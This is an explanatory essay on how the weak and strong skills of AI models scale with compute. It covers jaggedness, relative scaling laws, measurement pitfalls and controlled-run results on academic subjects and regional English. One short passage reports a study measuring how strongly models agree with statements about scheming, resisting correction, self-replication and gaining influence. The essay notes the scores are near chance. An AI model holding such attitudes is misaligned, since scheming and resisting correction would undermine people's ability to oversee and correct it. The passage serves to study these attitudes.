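# How AI's weak skills improve with compute, compared with its strong ones

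## What the question asks and what each view predicts

Jaggedness is the usual name for large differences in how well one AI system does on tasks that people find similarly hard. A chatbot may solve a competition math problem and then miscount the letters in a word. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023, as he recounts in *The Shape of AI*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later spread the related phrase "jagged intelligence".

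A lagging skill is one on which a model is far weaker, relative to people, than it is on most other skills. Hardly anyone disputes that today's models have lagging skills, but people disagree about what will happen to these skills as developers put more computation into their models. On the transient view, lagging skills will catch up as AI improves, while on the lasting view, some will stay far behind however much AI improves elsewhere.

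### Three contrasts

In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions whose answers are hard to find with a web search. The same models struggled to say whether two lines on a plain white background cross once or twice.

The line test comes from Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*. They generated 1,800 images, each with two bent lines that cross zero, one or two times, and asked four models to count the crossings. GPT-4o was right 42% of the time, Claude 3 Sonnet 43%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%. Guessing gives 33%, and the researchers expected people to get 100%. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, which might seem to require more than seeing whether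 lines cross. The team also probed two small open models and found that the image-processing part held enough information to count the crossings almost perfectly, but the language part failed to turn it into the right answer. All the models in Toner's pairing date from 2024, so the scores describe only that generation.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts such contrasts on a common scale. For each task, it computes z = (x − μ) / σ, where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. So z is the number of standard deviations the model scored above or below the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, where the human average was 6.24, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which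 gives z = −1.02. The paper treats the mathematics baseline as an expert one, so comparing the model with the general public would probably show a larger contrast.

By November 2026 the weak spots looked different. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He thought the remaining jaggedness was in taste and judgment, no longer in simple errors. The model wrote a research paper on company registrations that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every critique with a new analysis and never cut anything. These are one user's impressions, but they complicate both views. Each particular gap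 might close while people keep finding new ones, so a list of closed gaps and a complaint about persistent jaggedness could both be correct.

### Compute, scores and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It increases with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Inference compute is the compute used to run the trained model, and it increases when, for example, the model reasons for longer before answering. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

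A scaling law is a regularity that researchers fit to many training runs. In the best-known form, a language model's error in predicting text falls by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute. That error is an average over many kinds of text, and an average can fall smoothly while some part of it falls slowly, stays flat or rises. Predicting how any one skill will change therefore requires that skill's own scaling slope, which is how fast its error falls, or its score rises, for each tenfold increase in compute.

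### The transient view

Toner's clearest example of the transient view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It shows compute growing over time against a scale of human ages, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and the straight line continues to an automated AI researcher. A single scale can't represent a system that is a doctoral student in chemistry and a toddler with line drawings. Toner therefore thinks that people who extend the line expect the present unevenness to go away. She sees the same expectation in talk of "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a human remote worker does, and in the argument that once AI can automate AI research it will fix its own weaknesses. She thinks the people who expect this might be right.

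The writer Tomas Pueyo drew a different picture, in which human ability is a fixed circle and AI is an irregular blob that grows inside it and eventually covers it. As Mollick describes the idea, AI may remain relatively bad at running a vending machine, but the human frontier hardly moves while the AI frontier grows fast, and a relative weakness matters little once AI is better than any person. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* draws a stronger conclusion from the same sketch, that the gaps between the spikes fill in with more compute, more data and better algorithms. In the version Mollick reports, those gaps can remain as long as the whole blob grows large enough to cover the circle.

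In *The Three AI Pills*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains about people who point to details that AI handles poorly and assume nobody will fix them. He expects AI to do approximately everything better than people "within our natural lifetimes", so some skills could still lag behind others by decades.

### The lasting view

Toner offers several reasons to expect unevenness to continue. Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for outputs that pass some check, works best where checking is easy. It is easy in mathematics and code, but not in business strategy or planning a family's summer camps. Some tasks also depend on context that is hard to give a model. A developer can paste in a code base, but Toner's colleague who manages research finances has to deal with many university portals and out-of-date guidance, and has to know whom to call. Some systems face adversaries who try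 to trick them, though a scientist's private assistant does not. And some work is physical, like that of her husband, a chemist who builds a part, finds that it doesn't quite work and builds another.

The reinforcement learning point directly concerns how fast a skill improves in training. Missing context and physical work have more to do with the situation a model has to operate in, and a benchmark may not measure them at all.

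Mollick's main example in *The Shape of AI* is memory. Language models do not permanently learn new tasks from use, so memory may be a skill that hardly improves with compute. He argues that if the problem proves harder than researchers expect, AI could be superhuman in many areas and still never do everything people do. The data scientist Colin Fraser redrew Pueyo's blob along these lines, as a spiky star. As The Algorithmic Bridge describes the drawing, scale lengthens the spikes, but the valleys between them stay deep.

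People who hold the lasting view mean different things by it. The weak version is that nearly everything improves, but with long delays between skills. Toner holds this version. She says that she is not calling any of these tasks impossible for AI, and that for many of them the curve is probably going up. She is interested in the order in which capabilities arrive and the time between them. The strong version, which Fraser's star fits, is that some skills are flat spots, where more compute brings no improvement. Mollick is harder to place. His passage on memory is closer to the strong version, but in the same essay he expects AI companies to break one bottleneck after another. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

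*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the weak view a mathematical form. Tasks are points on a line, and the AI knows the right answer at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task x between known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a), which is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Scaling increases λ, the number of known points per unit of length. The average error over all tasks is 1/(3λ), so doubling λ halves it, and no task gets worse.

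The unevenness still remains. Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. Doubling the pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but someone walking across still spends 80% of the way on the long spans. The difference between the spans has halved, from 6 metres to 3, while the ratio is still four to one, so whether the jaggedness has shrunk depends on whether it is measured by the difference or the ratio. The result also assumes that scaling adds new points at random. A developer who aimed them at the widest gaps would make the gaps more even.

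### Catching up with what, and by what means

"Catching up" is ambiguous, as Pueyo's sketch showed. It can mean that a lagging skill reaches a fixed human level, or that it reaches the level of the model's own strong skills.

In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) measure AI progress against human performance. They report that between 2023 and 2026, frontier systems passed documented human expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks. Morris and colleagues propose measuring how much a single model's performance relative to people varies across tasks, using the standard deviation of its z-scores. This index equals 0 when the model is better or worse than people by the same margin on every task. A model that beat people at every task could still have a high index if the margins were very different.

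In the worked example by Morris and colleagues, the weak skill catches up in only one of the two senses. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the z-score on visual puzzles rose from −1.02 to 0.47, passing the human average, but it remained below the z-score on mathematics, which rose from 1.99 to 2.29. The gap between the two skills narrowed from 3.0 to 1.8 standard deviations, and the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. The example uses just two tasks and is meant only to illustrate the method. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to endure, though they grant that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its deficits.

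"Improving with compute" can also mean two things. In the narrow sense, a developer trains several models by the same method on the same kind of data and changes only the amount of compute. In the broad sense, this year's models are compared with last year's, after data, methods and spending have all changed. Aschenbrenner (2024) makes a forecast in the broad sense. He expects compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, more efficient algorithms to add about as much again, and "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can act, to bring further gains. Because his forecast combines all three, an experiment that raised compute alone and found no improvement over some range would not refute it.

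The distinction matters more now that developers train for particular weaknesses. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. If a model is better with spreadsheets than its predecessor, the reason may be that someone paid for that training. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, but he also names continual learning, memory and consistency as problems that researchers must solve first. His forecast therefore depends on new methods as well as larger training runs. A theoretical paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), argues that scaling alone need not remove jaggedness,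 because training improves some skills more strongly than others, and that some lasting gaps may exist because a skill gets too little training, not because models can't learn it. If that is right, a skill could fail to improve with compute alone but still improve over the years, once a developer redirects the training.

### Four patterns

As compute grows, a lagging skill can follow one of four patterns that keep it behind, at least for a while.

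A weak skill can improve more slowly than the strong skills. The relative slope, the difference between the two scaling slopes, then favours the strong skill, and the gap between them widens. The weak lasting view predicts this, but the transient view is also consistent with it if catching up means reaching a human level, because a slowly improving skill can still reach that level eventually. The two views then differ on how long that takes. Suppose a skill sits 20 points below the human score and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase in compute. It needs four such increases, which take eight years if compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year. If catching up means drawing level with the model's own strong skills, the transient view has to predict that the weak skill improves faster than they do.

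Performance on a skill can stay flat as compute grows. The strong version of the lasting view predicts that this will happen for some skills no matter how much compute is added. The weak version doesn't require any plateaus, and the transient view allows only temporary ones.

Performance can get worse as compute increases, which researchers call inverse scaling. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists this among the known kinds of jaggedness, both for larger models on certain benchmarks and for models that spend more steps on reasoning. Neither view depends on inverse scaling. A decline that continued indefinitely would fit the strong lasting view and be hard to reconcile with the transient view. A decline that reversed at larger scale, known as U-shaped scaling, would be largely compatible with the transient view.

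It can also jump, with little or no visible progress for a long stretch and then a steep rise. Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one problem that holds a whole system back. Image generation was such a problem for slide-making. AI companies had their models build slides by writing code, with dull results, until Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a single picture. That jump came with a new product, so it reflects progress over calendar time, not compute alone. Morris and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether sudden rises with scale are real or a by-product of how a test is scored.

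Both views are compatible with jumps. The transient view is right only if every important flat stretch ends, by a jump or a gradual rise. Mollick also expects many "lurches", but in his experience each one so far has left new edges where the work still needs people. A flat stretch that will end in a jump can look permanent, because until then the scores look just like those of a skill that will never improve.

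## How the slopes of two skills are measured and compared

To tell whether a skill is improving slowly or not at all, or whether the gap between two skills is closing or widening, a researcher needs a curve for each skill and a rule for comparing the curves. Some choices about the curves or the rule can reverse the answer.

### Dividing one power law by another

The usual curve is the scaling law in its best-known form, a power law:

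E(F) = αF^(−β)

In the power law E = αF^(−β), F is the training compute in FLOP and E is the error. The constant α sets the overall level of the error, and β determines how fast it falls as compute increases. Taking logarithms gives log E = log α − β log F, so log error plotted against log compute is a straight line with slope −β. If β is 0.10, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, a reduction of 21%. If β is 0.05, the reduction is 11%.

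Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compare two skills by dividing one such curve by the other. They call the skill of interest the treatment and the reference skill the baseline. With a weak skill as the treatment and a strong one as the baseline, the ratio is

G(F) = E(treatment) / E(baseline) = γF^(Δβ)

where γ = α(treatment) / α(baseline) and Δβ = β(baseline) − β(treatment). The exponents subtract because dividing powers of the same number subtracts them. γ captures the initial disparity, and Δβ is the relative slope.

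If Δβ is negative, the weak skill's error falls faster and the ratio shrinks. If Δβ is zero, both errors fall by the same proportion, so a weak skill with three times the error of the strong one still has three times the error at any larger scale. If Δβ is positive, the ratio grows, even though both skills may be improving. (In the paper's charts the sign is the other way round, and a positive number means that the gap is closing.)

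This method separates where two skills start from how fast they improve. A weak skill can start far behind just because its test text is inherently harder to predict, so a large starting gap is weak evidence of how the skill responds to compute. Held and colleagues applied the method to 255 models and found that some gaps closed and others widened.

A weak skill with a negative Δβ can still take many years to catch up. Suppose it has twice the error of the strong skill and Δβ is −0.05. The two errors become equal once compute has grown by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. That takes twelve years at the growth rate Aschenbrenner assumed, half an order of magnitude a year.

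Even a small difference in exponents produces an advantage that grows with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares two language-model training methods with different exponents. The better method had a 1.6-fold compute advantage at 10^20 FLOP, where the main measurements end, and the fitted curves predict a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 FLOP. One larger run, at about 10^21 FLOP, matched the predicted curve, but the remaining four orders of magnitude are extrapolation.

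### A positive slope can be flat in practice

Under a power law, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much compute. That is 2^10, or about 1,000 times as much, for a skill with β = 0.10, and 2^20, or about a million times as much, for one with β = 0.05. The second skill has half the slope, so the multiple of compute it needs is about a thousand times larger. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate, the error halves in six years for the first skill and twelve for the second.

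At β = 0.01 the factor is about 10^30. A tenfold increase in compute would reduce an error of 40% to 39.1%, a change that most tests can't detect. The skill is improving mathematically, but for anyone using the model it is effectively flat. So two people who disagree about whether a skill improves with compute may agree about the curve and differ only on how slow an improvement can be and still count.

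### Errors that more compute cannot remove

The plain power law implies that enough compute will bring the error as close to zero as one likes. Scaling laws for text prediction therefore often include a constant, as in the form that *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives, where the error is a falling power of model size plus a term that remains however large the model gets. In the notation above:

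E(F) = E∞ + αF^(−β)

Text has an irreducible error because nobody can predict every next word. A benchmark has one if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong.

Suppose a skill has an error of 32%, of which 12 points are irreducible and the other 20 fall with compute at β = 0.10. A thousandfold increase in compute halves the reducible part, bringing the total error to 22%, and another thousandfold increase brings it to 17%. The error keeps falling but stays above 12%, so it never reaches a target of 10%. A researcher who saw only the fall from 32% to 22% and fitted a plain power law to it would expect to reach the target with about two million times more compute.

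The constant is hard to estimate, even from hundreds of runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 training runs from a chart in a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues and refitted the same formula. It estimated the constant, called the irreducible loss, at 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original study (loss is the standard measure of error in text prediction). Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

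The ratio that Held and colleagues use omits each skill's irreducible error. If two skills have different irreducible errors, then with enough compute the ratio of their total errors will settle at the ratio of their irreducible errors, whatever Δβ suggested at small scale. A skill's slope also depends on the training data. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models on a mix of web text, code and mathematics, and another on web text alone. The second set scored at chance on code and mathematics, so a flat curve for either skill in those models would reflect the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that scaling laws may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience.

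### Points, error ratios and log-odds

Suppose more compute raises a model's score from 60% to 76% on a weak skill and from 90% to 95% on a strong one. Whether the weak skill is catching up depends on the scale. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 19, but the odds of success rise by the same factor on both skills, about 2.1, so the gap in log-odds doesn't change.

| Scale | Weak skill | Strong skill | Gap |
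|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 60 → 76 | 90 → 95 | narrows, from 30 points to 19 |
| Error rate | 40% → 24% | 10% → 5% | widens, from a ratio of 4.0 to 4.8 |
| Log-odds of success | 0.41 → 1.15 | 2.20 → 2.94 | stays at 1.79 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The weaker skill rose from 60% to 76%, so its odds rose from 1.5 to about 3.2. The stronger skill rose from 90% to 95%, so its odds rose from 9 to 19. Both odds grew by a factor of 2.11, so the two skills improved equally in log-odds.

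Someone who counts finished tasks cares about percentage points, but the error rate matters more to someone who has to find and correct the mistakes. The strong skill now needs half as much correction as before, and the weak one needs 60% as much. Held and colleagues prefer ratios because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in what a big model can do.

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the top. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a version of the scaling law in which the log-odds of error, rather than the log of the error, change linearly with log compute. Using log-odds turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line with a single slope. The two versions nearly coincide at low error rates,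 where the odds of failure almost equal the failure rate. They differ most when the error is large, as it often is for a lagging skill.

A skill near 50% is on the steepest part of its S-shaped curve and a skill near 95% is on a shallow part, so the first gains more percentage points even if both have the same slope in log-odds. A chart in percentage points will then show weak skills catching up, which is easy to mistake for a difference in log-odds slope. I would trust a claim of catching up more if it also held for log-odds or the error ratio.

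### Guessing, floors and ceilings

All these scales rely on the score as a measure of the skill, but random guessing gets 25% on a test with four options. Krajewski and colleagues correct for this with (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random), where Q is the accuracy and Q_random the accuracy from guessing. A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%, while 40% on a test with open answers stays at 40%. In the line-crossing test from the previous section, where guessing gives 33%, GPT-4o's 42% becomes about 13%. For their multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues estimated Q_random by training ten very small models and averaging their scores, rather than assuming a value.

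A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that a real improvement doesn't show up in the scores. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem rises fivefold, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. On a test of 100 problems, the expected number of right answers rises only from 0.05 to 0.25, so the model will most likely score zero both times and the curve will look flat.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how much this can matter. They tested Delphi, a series of models trained on one recipe with between 3×10^18 and 10^23 FLOP, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The scores stayed at the noise floor until 10^22 FLOP, and then the largest model got 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the models up to 10^22 FLOP underestimated that score by 12 points.

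They address this by making the test easier by degrees. In one version, they put a worked solution in the prompt and hide some of its words. With half the words visible, every model from 9×10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7%, so the small models could be told apart. They then fit a single S-curve to compute and the amount of help together, and use it to predict scores with no help. The best version for Delphi combines the small model's choice of each next word with the choice of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Fitted only to models of at most 10^20 FLOP, it predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points. The method needs a correct solution to every problem, and Delphi was the only one of their five model families built as a scaling series, so it isn't clear how well this accuracy carries over.

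A test can also be too easy or too badly marked to show progress. Suppose 3% of its questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model's true error on the others falls from 2% to 1%. Its measured error falls by only a fifth, from 4.9% to 4.0%, although its true error has halved. Even with a perfect key, comparing small error rates takes many questions. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests of harmful behaviour, calculates that detecting a fall in a failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model.

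If a weak skill scores near chance, the test's floor can make it look stuck even when it is improving, which favours the view that its lag will last. A strong skill near the test's ceiling shows slower measured progress, so the weak one appears to catch up. Krajewski and colleagues avoid the floor problem by fitting only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, but that rule discards the models that would show whether a lagging skill is improving below the floor.

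### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

Another way to see below the floor is to look at the probability the model gives to the right answer. If that probability rises from 1% to 20% while some wrong answer has 50%, the model still picks the wrong answer and its accuracy doesn't change. But its loss on the question, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 4.6 to 1.6. (For the same reason, scoring that gives credit only for an exact match can make gradual progress look like a jump.)

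The two-step method uses this. In the first step, researchers fit a power law that predicts the loss on a task from compute. In the second, they fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that predicts accuracy from loss:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the floor, a + b is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. k is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls. The first step requires models trained in a controlled way. Held and colleagues trained many models at each compute budget, with different balances between model size and data, and used the one with the lowest loss. The second step doesn't require knowing the compute, so it can use published models from other developers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, they found that their curve also described Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, which they had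 left out of the fit.

The first step can fail because of the question format rather than the skill itself. Held and colleagues gave models the MMLU questions in three formats and calculated R², the share of the variance in loss that scale explained. In the usual format, the model sees the options and researchers score the probability of a single letter, such as "A". Scale explained just 28% of the variance in this format. When the prompt left out the options and researchers scored the full text of each answer, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 57.7%. In the third format, the prompt showed the options and researchers scored the letter together with the answer text. Scale then explained 61%, and the best accuracy was 81.3%. So the question format may make a weak skill's curve noisy, and it may also account for part of the difference between two skills' curves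 if the skills are tested in different formats.

The second step is also unreliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with identical training loss differed substantially on tasks. Accuracy also depends on how much probability a model gives to wrong answers, which the loss on the right answer doesn't measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven weak models by their loss on reference solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The agreement with the true ranking was slightly worse than chance. The models were hard to rank because they all scored between 1.7% and 3.0%, but such cases are common with lagging skills.

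Krajewski and colleagues argue for predicting accuracy directly from compute. The two-step method predicts loss first and then accuracy from loss, so an error in the loss carries over into the accuracy. Across twelve benchmarks, their direct formula predicted the accuracy of larger models with an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. This was a short extrapolation, though, since the larger models had at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit. The direct method seems the better choice for a skill that is clearly above chance. Below that, there is no trend in accuracy to fit, and a researcher has to use loss or hints instead.

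### How many models and how many questions

A line through a few noisy points almost always has some slope, so researchers have to show that the slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They often use the bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing a new random sample from the runs, allowing repeats, and refitting the line to see how much the slope varies. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) uses 1,000 such samples and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the confidence interval. Held and colleagues interpret the sign of Δβ only if a bootstrap test gives P < 0.05.

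This works badly with very few models. Ruan and colleagues note that scaling studies often have only three to five models from one family. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the bootstrap as "essentially degenerate" with three points, because the points almost fully determine the line. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) calls five models "a safe bet" for reliable predictions and recommends more.

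Five models can still be too few to detect a small slope. Suppose five models are evenly spaced over a hundredfold range of compute, and their errors scatter by about 5% around the true line. By the standard formula for a regression line, the fitted β has to exceed about 0.04 to differ significantly from zero. With twenty models over the same range, the threshold falls to about 0.015. Spreading the original five over a ten-thousandfold range lowers it nearly as much, to 0.02.

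Comparing two slopes is harder, because both are uncertain. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which used 240 runs, each exponent had a standard error of about 0.02. If the slopes of two skills had independent errors of that size, they would have to differ by about 0.055 for the difference to be statistically significant, so the slopes of 0.10 and 0.05 in the halving example would fall just short. This estimate is pessimistic, because their five-parameter formula is harder to fit than a straight line and because researchers usually test both skills on the same models. An unlucky training run therefore tends to raise the error on both skills, and its effect partly cancels out of the ratio.

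Repeating runs with different random seeds also helps. With one seed per compute budget, van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts for Delphi were off by 10.2 points on average. Adding more seeds and two more budgets reduced the average error to 3.3 points.

The number of test questions sets a separate limit. If two systems answer the same n questions and disagree on a share d of them, the smallest difference in accuracy that a test will detect with 80% probability, at a 1% significance level, is about 3.42√(d/n) (*PolyRoute*, 2026). Suppose one model has ten times the compute of another and they disagree on a fifth of the questions. Detecting a gain of 5 points then takes about 940 questions, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 23,000. Many published comparisons do not meet this kind of standard. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that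 three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

Scores on tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, also vary from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the usual formula, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 35 runs of each agent, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine.

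To show that a skill is flat, a researcher has to choose a margin and show that any change lies within it. Finding no significant change isn't enough, since a small test will rarely find one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many questions are needed to compare a model with a compressed copy of itself. For a margin of 2 points either way and an 80% chance of success, it takes 2,164 questions from MMLU or 749 from GPQA, assuming that the true difference is zero. The number rises with the share of answers that change between the two models. Models of different sizes probably disagree more often than a model and its copy, so comparing them would take more questions. If a skill was picked because it scored badly, bad luck probably also lowered that score somewhat, so the skill will tend to score better on a retest even if the model hasn't improved.

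## Which gaps close and which widen in controlled training runs

To measure relative slopes, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text. CommonPile holds only permissively licensed text, including public legal documents and academic work from many fields. DCLM Baseline is a filtered crawl of the web, and Nemotron-CC combines web text with synthetic rephrasings of it. Training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP.

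### Academic subjects converge

The MMLU test covers STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), humanities such as law and philosophy, social sciences, and a miscellaneous group that includes health and business. Held and colleagues used STEM as the baseline. The table shows how far the loss on each of the other groups lagged behind the loss on STEM at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

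| Training text | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile | −29% → within 5% | −16% → within 5% | −19% → within 5% |
| DCLM Baseline | −21% → −12% | −8% → −2% | −4% → parity |
| Nemotron-CC | −21% → −4% | −9% → parity | −8% → parity |

Every gap narrowed on every collection. The weak subjects improved faster than the strong one, as the transient view predicts in its more demanding sense. On Nemotron-CC, the STEM loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and the humanities loss from 3.16 to a projected 1.61. The exponents are about 0.10 for STEM and 0.15 for humanities, so the relative slope Δβ is about −0.05.

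The pace varied a lot, however. On DCLM Baseline, humanities lagged by 21 points, and a hundredfold increase in compute closed only 9 of them. At that pace, closing the other 12 would take between two and three more tenfold increases. Held and colleagues point out that web crawls contain little good legal and philosophical text, while CommonPile contains much more. Humanities gained most on CommonPile but also started furthest behind there, so the supply of relevant text is a poor explanation for the starting gaps, though it fits the pace of catching up better.

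If the two Nemotron-CC power laws continued, the humanities loss would equal the STEM loss at about 2×10^20 FLOP and then fall below it. By 10^25 FLOP, the STEM loss would be 1.7 times the humanities loss, which is hard to believe. At least one of the curves probably bends somewhere beyond the measured range, so the experiment shows convergence up to 10^20 FLOP but doesn't show what happens after the curves meet.

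### Regional varieties of English diverge

For regional English, Held and colleagues used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per region from speakers and writers with at least a high-school education. They used only the written part because the American spoken part is unavailable. The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of text, so lower means better prediction.

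Prediction improved for every region, but the gap with American English narrowed for some and widened for others. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for Canada, depending on the training text. It narrowed by at most 0.1 points for Singapore, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points for Nigeria and by 0.5 to 0.9 points for Sri Lanka. This fits the weak version of the lasting view, since none of these varieties was a flat spot.

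Because the slopes differ, the order of the regions can change. In the models trained on DCLM Baseline, Canadian English began further behind than Sri Lankan English and overtook it at 3×10^19 FLOP. The paper reports that on CommonPile, Singapore began slightly behind Nigeria and overtook it at 6×10^19 FLOP, and that at 10^20 FLOP Singapore was about 2% and Nigeria about 5% behind American English. These figures are inconsistent, because two curves whose slopes differ by less than a point per tenfold increase in compute can't move three points apart while compute less than doubles. The direction of the change is probably right, but I would not rely on the exact crossing point.

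In the third comparison, Held and colleagues measured attitudes rather than skills, using the probability that the models gave to answers expressing risky attitudes in 154 sets of questions. Agreement with statements about self-improvement, influence and self-replication rose with compute. Agreement with statements about scheming and resisting correction stayed flat or fell, by at most 0.39 points per tenfold increase in compute. But all the averages were between about 49% and 53% on questions with two possible answers, so the models were answering almost at random, and these curves are weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

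### How often the training text covers a topic

One explanation for the unequal slopes is that models see more text from some regions than from others. Held and colleagues estimated how many English speakers in each region were online when researchers collected the corpus. Across ten regions, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the slopes, depending on the training text. Regions with ten times as many speakers tended to have slopes about 0.3 to 0.4 points better per tenfold increase in compute. The starting gaps were not clearly related to the number of speakers.

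The correlation of 0.82 is strong, but it is based on only ten regions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.95. The three training collections are not three independent tests, because the regions are the same each time. The number of speakers online is also only a stand-in for the amount of text from each region. Regions with many speakers online might differ in other ways, such as how closely their written English resembles American English.

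Held and colleagues connect the result to a theory by Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, who modelled how a group's error depends on its share of the training data. In their law,

error = σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number of examples from all groups, and δ is the group's irreducible error. The constant σ² sets how much the error depends on n_g, and τ² sets how much it depends on n. The exponents p and q are the same for every group.

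The theory supports the correlation less than it first seems to. If a group makes up a fixed share s of the data, then n_g = s·n, and the first term becomes σ² · s^(−p) · n^(−p). A smaller share increases this term by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent of n. So if only the first term matters, a rare group stays behind by the same ratio at every scale.

The gap can still change when both terms matter. Suppose p = 0.1, q = 0.3, σ² = 1, τ² = 10 and there is no irreducible error. One group supplies 50% of the examples and another 1%. With a thousand examples in total, the rare group's error is 1.14 times the common group's. With a million, it is 1.30 times, because the shared term shrinks faster and the other term, which is larger for the rare group, makes up more of the error. Over a hundredfold range, such as the one in the 255-model experiment, the gap would appear to keep widening,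 although the ratio can never exceed 1.48.

Rolf and colleagues also fitted a version with separate exponents for each group, and found it more realistic. For book reviews, for example, the exponent for a group's own data was 0.074 for history and 0.020 for fantasy. But these fits are unstable, because different parameters describe the same data almost equally well. When the team used ten small pilot samples to choose the best mix for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The models were small classifiers, such as random forests, which have little in common with language models.

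The equal-exponent law does imply a remedy. Extra examples help most where there are few, so the training mix with the lowest average error gives a small group more than its share of the population. With p = 0.5 and groups that are otherwise alike, a group with 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. Held and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether targeted data can reverse an unfavourable slope in language models.

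### Rare facts

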